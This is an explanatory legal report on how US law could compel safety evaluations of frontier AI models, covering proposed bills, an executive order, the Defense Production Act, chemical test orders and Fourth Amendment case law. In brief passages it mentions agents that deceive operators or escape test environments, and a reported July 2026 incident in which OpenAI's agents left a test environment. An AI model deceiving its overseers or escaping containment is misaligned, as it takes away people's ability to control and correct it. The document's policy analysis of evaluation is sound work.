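# Legal safeguards for government-compelled evaluation of AI models in the United States

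## What a compelled evaluation is and where US law stands

A compelled evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that the law requires its developer to permit, carry out or pay for. As of December 2026, no US federal statute required one for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Government testers examine such models before release, but only with the developer's agreement. Members of both parties have proposed making the tests compulsory. Anyone who drafts or judges a power to compel tests must decide how far to protect the developer's trade secrets, budget, release dates and claim to a fair procedure.

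### What an evaluation involves

The simplest evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with scored answers. Evaluators also probe a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, and observe models working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human prompting. Agents are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluation, explained in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that a check of the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way, so the evaluator has to look at every step. The access an evaluator needs therefore depends on the test. A benchmark requires only the model's answers, while an agent test requires full logs, and some work may require the model weights, the numbers learned in training that are enough to run or copy the model.

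Congress could compel an evaluation in three ways. It could have an agency test the model, which yields the most independent evidence but gives the government access to the developer's secrets. It could let the agency issue a test order, which requires the company to test its own model and hand over the data. The company then keeps most of its secrets, but the public depends on results from a firm with a product to sell. Or it could require the developer to hire a private outside evaluator to examine the model or the company under a legal mandate. The developer pays, and its secrets go to a firm that may also work for its rivals.

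Lawmakers disagree about who should test for which risks. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, as MeriTalk reported in November 2026. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee assigned biological and nuclear weapons to national security experts, and agents that deceive their operators or escape a test environment perhaps to private testers. Both accounts leave weapons to the government. Clearances matter much less for agent tests that use no classified material, so the main argument against using private testers for those tests is their lack of capacity.

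### One evaluation from demand to restriction

Suppose a company plans to release a model in two months, and the evaluating body (the agency Congress has designated) wants to know whether the model would help a novice make a chemical weapon. The agency begins with a demand, a written order that specifies the model, the risk, the access required and a deadline. The developer will want to know the order's legal basis. It will also want pre-compliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker considers any objection before penalties for refusal start. The public needs the demand to come while the release can still change and to cover the version the company intends to sell.

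The evaluators next need access to the model. For a weapons question, they will probably ask for a version without safeguards, since refusals hide what a model knows and determined users find ways around them. Developers already supply such versions "frequently", according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The developer's main interest at this stage is secrecy, because a rival could run the model with stolen weights. The public shares the developer's interest in tight security, because a stolen copy without safeguards would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

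Evaluators need good test questions. One example is DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the government's AI testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts chose 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale keeps the data out of circulation because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they can score well on familiar questions without having the underlying ability. The government therefore also has confidential material to protect. During the test, the developer is concerned about the staff time and computing it uses and each day it delays the release.

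Disputes are most likely to start over the finding. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem and reported accuracy of around 50% in general and roughly 67% for the best. These scores alone do not show danger. Evaluators want to measure uplift, the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows, and correct answers are only indirect evidence of what a novice could do with them in a laboratory. Scale also found that models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use (open to good or harmful ends) still answered it in most cases. An agency could read that as weak safeguards, while the developer could reply that most chemistry with a possible harmful use is ordinary work. The developer needs to know the method and the threshold to support that reply. If the questions stay secret, it may face a finding it cannot check, but the public wants a finding the company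 did not influence.

Publishing the results can drive away the developer's customers, disclose technical detail and show attackers where a model is weak. If the results stay secret, customers and Congress have to rely on what the agency or the company tells them. Restriction comes last. The agency might require stronger filters, postpone the release or forbid it, and if it makes a mistake, the company could lose a product on which it has spent heavily. The company's claim to a fair hearing is strongest at this stage, and so is the public's claim to a quick decision, because nobody can recall weights once a developer has posted them for download.

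Three legal terms cover most of what the developer has at stake:

- A **trade secret** is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unreleased weights and training methods will usually qualify, and they lose that status once they become public. Trade secrets belong to a wider class, confidential business information, which agencies may withhold from the public.
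- A **taking** is a government appropriation of private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. The Supreme Court has accepted that a trade secret can be property for this purpose. The rule does not forbid the appropriation; it obliges the government to pay.
- **Due process** is the notice and fair hearing that the government owes before, or sometimes soon after, it deprives someone of liberty or property. Courts ask for more procedure as the stakes and the risk of error rise, and for less when the government has an urgent need to act.

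### Testing by agreement

Existing federal testing rests on agreements between AI developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department's NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated their terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then, according to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

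The administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn, though the agreements and much of the proposed legislation use the older name. AP reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials also told AP anonymously that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Only those two people support that claim, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. If the claim is true, it should worry developers as well as safety advocates, since a company under a compulsory order would have good reason to want an evaluator with some independence from politics.

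President Trump opened a second voluntary channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", a designation that imposes no duty. The same agencies were to design a framework under which a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Section 3(c) bars reading the section to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so the chemistry evaluation described above would have to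 rest on a CAISI agreement.

An earlier draft, from May, allowed a window of up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). As the law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the 30 days run before release to "trusted partners", a limited group with early access, not before release to the public.

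The order gives participating developers little protection. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and nobody outside government can comment on them. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a company whose secrets leaked could not sue on the order's promise of confidentiality. It would need a separate contract or some other law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, find no penalty for non-participation but expect that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being selected as trusted partners.

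Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, which expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer outside the briefing could not read the confidentiality terms that would apply when it handed over a model.

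Later that month the administration turned to self-policing. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord with commitments to internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is also voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies hire these auditors themselves, whereas other proposals would have the government license auditors.

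### The competing proposals

| Proposal | Who would test or set the tests | Mandatory? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Department of Energy | Yes | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not enacted |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Yes | Introduced 10 November 2026; before two House committees |
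| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed outside evaluators | Yes | Introduced in the House; under revision in November 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Outside evaluators with a CAISI licence | Yes, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Discussion draft |
| S. 3952 | NIST's AI centre | No | Introduced in the Senate; not enacted |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | In dispute | Yes | No public text as of mid-September 2026 |
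| Cantwell principles | Government and private testers, to NIST standards | Yes | Outline of 7 October 2026, without bill text |

The proposals differ most over who should hold the power. The American AI Security Act would give an intelligence agency access before release, while the FRONTIER Act would send private evaluators into the company. The discussion draft would keep CAISI as licensor and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present allocation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

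The Senate draft went further in one respect, since it would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms from a Reuters report citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz, according to Roll Call, favoured a role for "independent judges".

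Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, took no part in those talks. Under her six-point principles, NIST would set standards for frontier models, with heightened oversight for dangerous capabilities, followed by "continuous" testing and independent audits. She did not specify how the rules would be enforced, but the committee aide said civil and criminal penalties were possible. Earlier in 2026 she had co-sponsored S. 3952, which would only have written the NIST centre into law and directed it to develop voluntary testing standards.

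All the introduced bills are about to lapse. Any that have not passed both chambers when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will lead the new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A testing mandate will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. It will also need Trump's signature unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto.

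Some sponsors have already begun to rewrite their bills. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal law. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

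## Defining who can be ordered, for which risks and on what finding

Sponsors who redraft their bills for the new Congress must decide how much to settle in the statute and how much to leave to the evaluating body. If the statute only told an agency to test AI models whenever national security required it, a developer could not tell whether the law covered its model, what it might have to hand over or what evidence could justify an order. A court might also later hold that Congress never granted the power the agency had been using. Lawmakers may still be drawn to a short grant of power because AI changes faster than Congress legislates.

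The Supreme Court increased that exposure in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled the *Chevron* decision. Under *Chevron*, courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, even when it is ambiguous. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and a court then checks that the agency stays within the limits Congress set and reasons soundly.

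The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to have clearly granted any power of great economic and political significance that an agency claims. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act did not authorize the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to shift power generation away from coal, partly because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact similar schemes. A power to hold back frontier models could well qualify as major. Congress has yet to enact any of the testing bills put before it, which would weigh against an agency that claimed the power under an older law.

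### What the Defense Production Act could support

Among older laws, the Defense Production Act of 1950 has the best claim to authorize compelled evaluations. It gives the President tools to steer industry for national defence, and its history shows how a loosely worded power grows. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a wartime statute that became a general-purpose tool under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". According to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, Congress itself extended the Act to natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies, and the Trump administration has since invoked it to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production.

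Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4555) lets the President obtain information, require reports and inspect a person's records, "premises or property" as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. Since 2003 the text has expressly included studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department relied on section 705 in 2024 when it proposed requiring regular reports on large AI training runs.

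The reach of section 705 of the Defense Production Act depends on what an official asks for. Results of tests that a developer has already run are existing records, and the section probably covers them if the government can tie them to a study of the industry. To run the model themselves, government evaluators would have to argue that "inspection" of "property" includes operating it with thousands of prompts. That reading is possible, and the words "in his discretion" help the government. But that discretion covers only what is needed to administer the Act, and whether a product could help someone make a weapon is a different question from whether industry can supply the armed forces. An order to produce new test data is even harder to justify under a text about obtaining information, and section 705 gives no power to postpone a release.

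As safeguards, the section allows the government to use it only after a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The first condition is weaker than it looks, because an executive order by Barack Obama, printed with the statute, allows the officer who holds the subpoena power, or someone that officer picks, to define the scope. The second could matter, since the government's AI testing centre may already hold results for the same model.

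The confidentiality clause bars publication or disclosure of information if the company requests confidential treatment, unless the President determines that secrecy is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The President has no duty to warn the company first. An official who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, as does a person who wilfully refuses to comply. The fine would mean little to a frontier developer, but the prison term would matter to its executives. The power lapses two years after the Act does. Section 705 is a usable basis for demanding reports, but a testing programme needs its own statute.

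### Which developers, and which risks

Existing bills set very different boundaries. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), an early bipartisan Senate bill led by Mitt Romney, died at the end of the last Congress. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) followed. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*.

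| Bill | Models covered | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | More than 10^26 operations in training; general-purpose, or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work; open to US users | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations in training | A list with very broad entries, from weapons to "healthy labor markets" |
| Warner's bill | High performance, actual or achievable by modification, at seriously risky tasks | National security, national economic security, public health or safety |

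A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations a computer performs while training the model. S. 5616 also defines a large data centre as one with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The advantage of a compute threshold is that the developer knows the total before training starts, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. But computing power is only a proxy for danger. The threshold could miss a small model tuned on weapons chemistry and cover a huge one that produces only video. S. 2938 also leaves open whether the total includes, for example, failed runs or the computing used to generate training data with another model.

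The computing threshold will become outdated as developers learn to do more with less computing. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. This protects developers from an agency expanding its own authority, but makes the definition nearly as hard to change as any other law. S. 5616 would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend any changes to Congress at least every two years.

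Revenue is a better guide to who can bear the cost. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft that relies on licensed outside evaluators, sets a $500 million revenue threshold that exempts start-ups and university laboratories and that an auditor can check. But revenue has little to do with danger. A well-funded company with no product yet may have almost no revenue and a very capable model. A threshold based on spending would cover that company, but lawmakers would need rules against splitting the spending among affiliates.

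Warner's capability trigger targets dangerous capabilities directly, but it is circular because a developer may not know that its model performs well at a dangerous task until somebody tests it. The phrase "could be modified to exhibit" adds to the uncertainty by covering capabilities that a skilled user might add later. To address this, Warner would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST to develop technical evaluations for deciding which capabilities count. Yet the duty to give access has no transition period, so it could bind developers before the board had met. A sounder arrangement would use computing power or spending to decide who must notify the agency of a new model, and evidence of capability to decide which models the agency can order into a demanding test.

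The list of risks determines what evaluators may look for, so it needs the same care. With a closed list like the one in S. 5616, developers know what to prepare for and judges have a standard for reviewing an order. But a closed list would miss dangers that Congress had not foreseen, and the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment, shows that such dangers need not involve a weapon. S. 2938 covers that kind of event, but its definition of losing control, read literally, includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", even a customer-service program that offers an unauthorised refund. Congress could keep a closed list, add a narrower definition of loss of control, and let the agency add other risks temporarily by public rulemaking, with each addition expiring unless Congress confirms it.

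Lawmakers must also choose between a standing duty, which applies to every covered model, and an order based on a finding about one model. A standing duty treats competing developers alike and applies even when the agency has no suspicions. However, it uses scarce evaluators on models that raise no new concern, and no official has to explain why a particular test is worthwhile. An order based on a finding requires that explanation, but the finding takes time and evidence.

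### What S. 2938 would require

S. 2938 would impose a standing duty. Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the bill, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee handling it, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she might have the influence to get the bill considered, but industry opposition could still stop it.

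The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme. Every covered developer would have to participate and hand over, on request, whatever is necessary to run it, including source code, training data, model weights, the software that implements the system and detailed information about its training and architecture. The duty would apply to anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system, and it could begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run. The bill would bar anyone who has not complied from deploying the model, which includes selling access to it or releasing its weights. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

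Developers must participate to deploy a model, but the bill sets no standard the model has to pass. A company could receive a report that its model helps novices make nerve agents and lawfully release the model the next day, so the bill is milder than its penalties suggest. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to turn into active regulation. The text supports that prediction, since it directs the department to recommend licensing procedures and to develop options that include "potential nationalization". Congress would still have to enact any of these measures.

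The bill requires the department to "offer" testing and the developer to "participate", but it does not define participation or set a date by which testing ends. A company that delivered its weights and then waited four months for a result could not be sure it was free to release the model. If it refused a request it thought unnecessary, the fine would accumulate while it disputed the request. A year of refusal would cost at least $365 million, or 73% of the revenue of a company at the discussion draft's $500 million threshold. The bill does not set a maximum fine or specify who would impose it.

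A few provisions protect developers. The department may demand only what is "necessary", it must give participants a formal report of the risks it evaluated, and the programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. But there is no confidentiality clause for the materials, no requirement of a finding before a demand, and no appeal. General federal law would fill part of the gap, since officials who leak trade secrets can face prosecution and companies can usually challenge final agency action in court. Neither rule would specify how the department must guard the weights or when it must finish the evaluation.

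### Whether Warner's bill is mandatory

Warner's bill would require providers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. The NSA would then share guidance, informed by testing, for "voluntary vendor actions". The access section includes no power to block a release, and the developer could ignore the guidance without penalty.

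NIST would refer violations, such as late access, to the Attorney General, who must first give the company seven days to withdraw the model and provide the access. After that, the fine is at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance. The company would therefore keep paying until the NSA delivered the guidance, and it does not control when that happens. The bill's warning period is still a safeguard that S. 2938 lacks. Providers could also contest the need to list a model on a separate public registry, but the bill has no matching procedure for contesting the duty to give access.

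### The chemical law's test orders

Neither bill requires the government to explain why it needs a particular test, but the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, does. Congress rewrote that law in 2016, partly because of long-standing concern that the EPA lacked authority to obtain information (Bowers, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, Congressional Research Service). Until then, the EPA could compel tests only by issuing a rule, after finding that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", that existing data were insufficient to settle the matter and that testing was necessary. In a court brief supporting the EPA, the environmental groups EDF and NWF (2023) argued that because the agency had to make these findings by rulemaking, it rarely had adequate or timely information. Both groups advocate stronger regulation, but Congress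 had a similar concern when it rewrote the law.

Section 4 of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, now lets the EPA order a manufacturer or processor to develop new information when the agency needs it for a risk evaluation. The EPA must publish a statement of need, but it does not have to show first that the chemical is dangerous. The statement must explain why the agency needs the information, how it used reasonably available information, and why it chose an order instead of a rule or an agreement with the company. The EPA must also justify any testing on vertebrate animals.

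The Act also requires testing in stages. The EPA begins with screening tests or an assessment of existing information, and orders more advanced tests only if those results call for them, unless available information justifies skipping the first step. The order must specify the test methods and a reasonable deadline, and the EPA must consider the relative cost of different methods and whether laboratories and staff will be available. The EPA reviews the methods at least once a year, which would be useful for AI too because a test can become outdated within months.

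Companies that make the same chemical may appoint one company, or a qualified third party, to run the test for all of them. A company whose chemical is equivalent to one already under test can apply for an exemption if its own data would duplicate the data from that test. It then reimburses the companies that paid. If they cannot agree on an amount, the EPA sets a fair one, taking into account market share and the effect on competition. The right to reimbursement lasts at least five years.

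Cost sharing would only partly carry over to AI. Unlike two drums of the same solvent, two companies' frontier models are not equivalent, so a result for one may reveal little about the other. Treating models as equivalent makes sense when several firms sell access to the same openly released model, or when a product is a lightly adapted version of a tested one. Developers could also share the cost of writing confidential test questions, which an evaluator can use on every model.

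### Why the first challenged order failed

The courts soon had to decide how much explanation the EPA owed. In March 2022 the EPA ordered seven companies to test how 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in making other chemicals, affects reproduction in earthworms and birds. The bird study required mixing the chemical continuously into the diet of bobwhite quail. The EPA had data on short-term exposure in birds but none on long-term exposure. Vinyl Institute, a trade group that managed the companies' consortium, agreed to run the tests but challenged the bird study in court. The July 2024 ruling was the first on the 2016 power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA’s Chemical Test Authority* (2024).

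The federal appeals court in Washington set the order aside and sent it back to the agency. Judge Henderson (2024), in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, applied the Act's standard of "substantial evidence in the record taken as a whole", which is stricter than the usual test for agency decisions. The EPA had discussed one 1979 study of chicken embryos but did not identify other relevant studies. It had data on long-term exposure in mammals but did not explain in the order why it could not apply them to birds. An EPA official offered an explanation in a declaration during the lawsuit, which was too late for the court to consider. The EPA had also dismissed alternatives to animal testing in two conclusory sentences.

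The EPA had many of the missing answers in its files. Unpublished spreadsheets listed the computer models it had considered, and its court brief gave sensible reasons for rejecting them. For example, one predicted hazards to aquatic species and another dealt with cancer in humans. A separate spreadsheet put the cost of the bird study at $288,283. The companies received this material only after they sued. Henderson held that the EPA "cannot rely on a non-public reason" to justify a test order, because a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Also, neither the public nor the unpublished record showed that the EPA had considered whether laboratories were available.

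The EPA won on two points that matter as much for AI. The court accepted speed as a sufficient reason for choosing an order over a rule or an agreement, and it did not require the EPA to prove that birds were exposed at a particular level before asking for the test. Judge Walker did not join those parts of the opinion, so they had only two votes. The court also refused to admit a consultant's report that the institute could have sent to the EPA earlier. The test order had given companies 30 days to submit existing studies in place of new tests, with extensions on request, and the EPA had ended testing duties for other chemicals after receiving such studies.

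### A finding for an AI test order

The case separates how much danger an agency must show from how well it must explain itself. An AI statute could borrow both halves. It could set the level of danger low, at reasonable grounds to think that the model may pose a listed risk, because the purpose of the test is to find out. In return, the order itself would have to state:

- the model and version, and the statutory criterion that covers it;
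- one risk from the statutory list, and the evidence that this model may pose it;
- the developer's and the government's existing test results, and why they leave the question open;
- why a test with less access to the model would not answer it;
- the method, the access level, the number of days, the estimated cost and the evaluators who are available;
- why the agency could not get the same test by agreement.

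For the company in the earlier example, which plans to release a model in two months, the agency might state that the release candidate scored well above earlier models on a confidential set of chemistry questions. It might add that the developer tested only the version with safeguards, and that no existing result measures whether novices perform better with the model's help, which more questions of the same kind would not show. It could therefore order a ten-day study with volunteers, using a version without safeguards on the developer's own servers so that the weights stay there. A judge could check each step, and an agency that had done the preparatory work could write the statement in a few days.

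A short standing duty could supply the first item of evidence in that statement. Every covered developer would notify the agency of a new model and let it run an inexpensive screening test, and the agency could order further testing only after stating a finding. This two-step design answers the environmental groups' complaint, since the agency would not need to prove anything before seeing its first data. The developer should also be able to answer an order with results it already holds, as chemical companies do, although a 30-day reply period would take up half of a two-month release schedule.

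Secret evidence is the hardest part to carry over to AI evaluations. An agency may have good reason to withhold the test questions, or intelligence about who is seeking a weapon, and a published order could not include them. The EPA's spreadsheets were not classified, so the court did not have to decide how to treat classified evidence. Congress would have to supply the rule. It could let the agency put sensitive evidence in a classified annex, provided the agency finishes the annex beforehand and gives it to the developer's security-cleared lawyers when it issues the order. The agency could then keep the evidence from the public but could not wait for a lawsuit to give its reasons.

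## Limiting how much of the model and company the evaluator may see

A written finding justifies a test, but the order must also specify how much of the model and the company the evaluators may see. The Fourth Amendment sets the outer limit by forbidding unreasonable searches and seizures. It protects businesses as well as homes, though less strongly. An agency can demand documents from a company fairly easily, but it usually needs the owner's consent or a judge's approval to send inspectors onto the premises.

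### Demands for documents and reports

The test for document demands comes from the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered salt producers to file further reports on how they were complying with a court decree. Two of them refused, arguing that the FTC had no power to ask. The Court upheld the order, holding that an agency's demand is valid if the agency has authority for the inquiry, the demand is "not too indefinite" and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not have to suspect a violation.

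An AI agency with a clear statute could easily meet that test when it asks for safety results the developer already holds. A demand for model weights would be harder to justify. One of the salt companies warned that the FTC might next make carmakers file automobiles along with their reports. The justices called the example extravagant and said the power to demand reports stopped well short of it. Weights are much more like the automobile than the report, because whoever holds them has the product. An agency that could demand only "reports" or "information" would therefore have a weak claim to them. If Congress wants the agency to have weights, it has to name them in the statute, as both S. 2938 and Warner's bill do.

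The salt companies had challenged the FTC's power outright and never asked it to narrow the order. The Court refused to consider whether the reports would cost too much, because companies must first make reasonable efforts to settle the terms with the agency. An AI statute could build on this rule by giving the developer a few days to propose a less intrusive test and requiring the agency to answer in writing, so that a judge would have both positions on paper.

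The companies also feared that the government would delay suing while fines mounted. The Court did not decide what remedy they would have, although it was not prepared to say that judges would be powerless. S. 2938 would impose uncapped daily fines, so a developer relying on that remark would risk a great deal of money.

### Inspections and the right to object first

The rules are stricter when officials want to enter and look around. The Occupational Safety and Health Act let inspectors into almost any American workplace at reasonable times, with no standards for choosing which ones. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry. This warrant is easier to get than a criminal one because the inspector only has to show that the visit follows reasonable standards, such as a neutral plan for selecting sites, not that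 the business has probably broken the law. A judge can issue it without hearing from the company.

S. 2938 has a similar weakness, since the word "necessary" is the only limit on what the Department of Energy may demand and from whom. A published plan would help, such as one that committed the agency to screening models in the order developers gave notice.

The clearest statement of the right to object before being penalized is the Supreme Court's decision in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. By five votes to four, the Court struck down the inspection rule because it gave operators no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. Without that chance,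 the majority reasoned, officers could exceed their authority or use inspections to harass a business, and the operator could resist only at the risk of arrest.

A city officer can issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without probable cause. The subpoena is reviewed only if the hotel objects, and an administrative law judge, who decides disputes within an agency, can do the review. If the officer reasonably suspects that the hotel will alter the register, police can guard it until the hearing. They can also get a warrant without telling the hotel. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought a quick look through a guest register was reasonable without these safeguards. His argument rested on how little the officers could see, so it would do little to help an AI agency defend an unreviewed demand for model weights.

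Some AI evaluations may not count as searches. If a government employee opens an ordinary account and sends prompts to a public model, the developer is showing the government only what it shows every customer. Testing an unreleased model on private servers is more likely to be a search. The appeals court in the hotel case found a search because the records were the hotels' private property and the hotels had a right to keep others from prying into them, and a developer has at least as strong a claim over an unreleased model. Copying the weights to a government computer goes further because it leaves the government in possession of them. Whether such access is also a taking is a separate question under the Fifth Amendment.

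### Whether AI development is closely regulated

The government can sometimes inspect a business in a closely regulated industry without a warrant or prior review. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard, asked for the owner's licence and records, and found stolen cars and parts by checking vehicle numbers against a police computer. The Supreme Court upheld the search because New York closely regulated the trade. Vehicle dismantlers had to register, pay a fee, keep a book of every vehicle and part, and display their registration number.

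Warrantless inspections of a closely regulated business must meet three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and the inspections must need to be warrantless to work. The inspection programme must also serve the purposes of a warrant by telling the owner that inspections will come and what they cover, and by limiting the officers' discretion over time, place and scope. The junkyard inspections passed partly because stolen parts move through a yard quickly, which made surprise important.

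The best precedent for an AI agency is the Supreme Court's decision in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). Douglas Dewey, the president of a Wisconsin quarry company, stopped a federal inspector who was following up on 25 safety violations and demanded a warrant. Quarries had come under federal inspection only in 1966, and Dewey argued that the exception to the warrant requirement covered only industries with a long history of regulation. The Court disagreed, giving more weight to how thorough and regular the regulation was than to its age. It said that a strict test of age would exempt new industries such as nuclear power from warrantless inspection, however dangerous they were.

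The hotel case gives AI developers a strong reply. In that case, the Supreme Court counted only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. It noted that people can use almost any business premises for crime, but said that hotels are not intrinsically dangerous. A general-purpose model is like a hotel in that most people use it for ordinary things. If tests showed that the model could give a novice working instructions for a nerve agent, the comparison with firearms would be more convincing, but a court would probably want evidence about the particular class of models before accepting it.

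The larger problem is that there is little federal regulation that could make frontier AI a closely regulated industry. Frontier developers need no federal licence and face no federal safety standards for their models. Congress also cannot count on an inspection power alone to make the industry closely regulated. Los Angeles did not argue that its inspection rule did this for hotels, and the majority said the city was wise not to. Rory Little observed in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* (2015) that the decision appeared to narrow the exception more generally.

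If Congress adopted licences, record-keeping duties, technical standards and a fixed schedule of inspections, the mine case would support treating frontier AI as closely regulated. Justice Stewart objected at the time that this reasoning let Congress remove constitutional protection from any industry by declaring it dangerous and regulating it heavily. Even under such a scheme, an agency would have trouble showing that it needed to skip the review. Surprise matters in mines because an operator who knows the inspector is coming can hide a hazard. Testing a model takes days of cooperation from a developer that already knows when it plans to release it, so surprise would matter mainly for inspecting records or checking that the model on sale is the one the evaluators tested.

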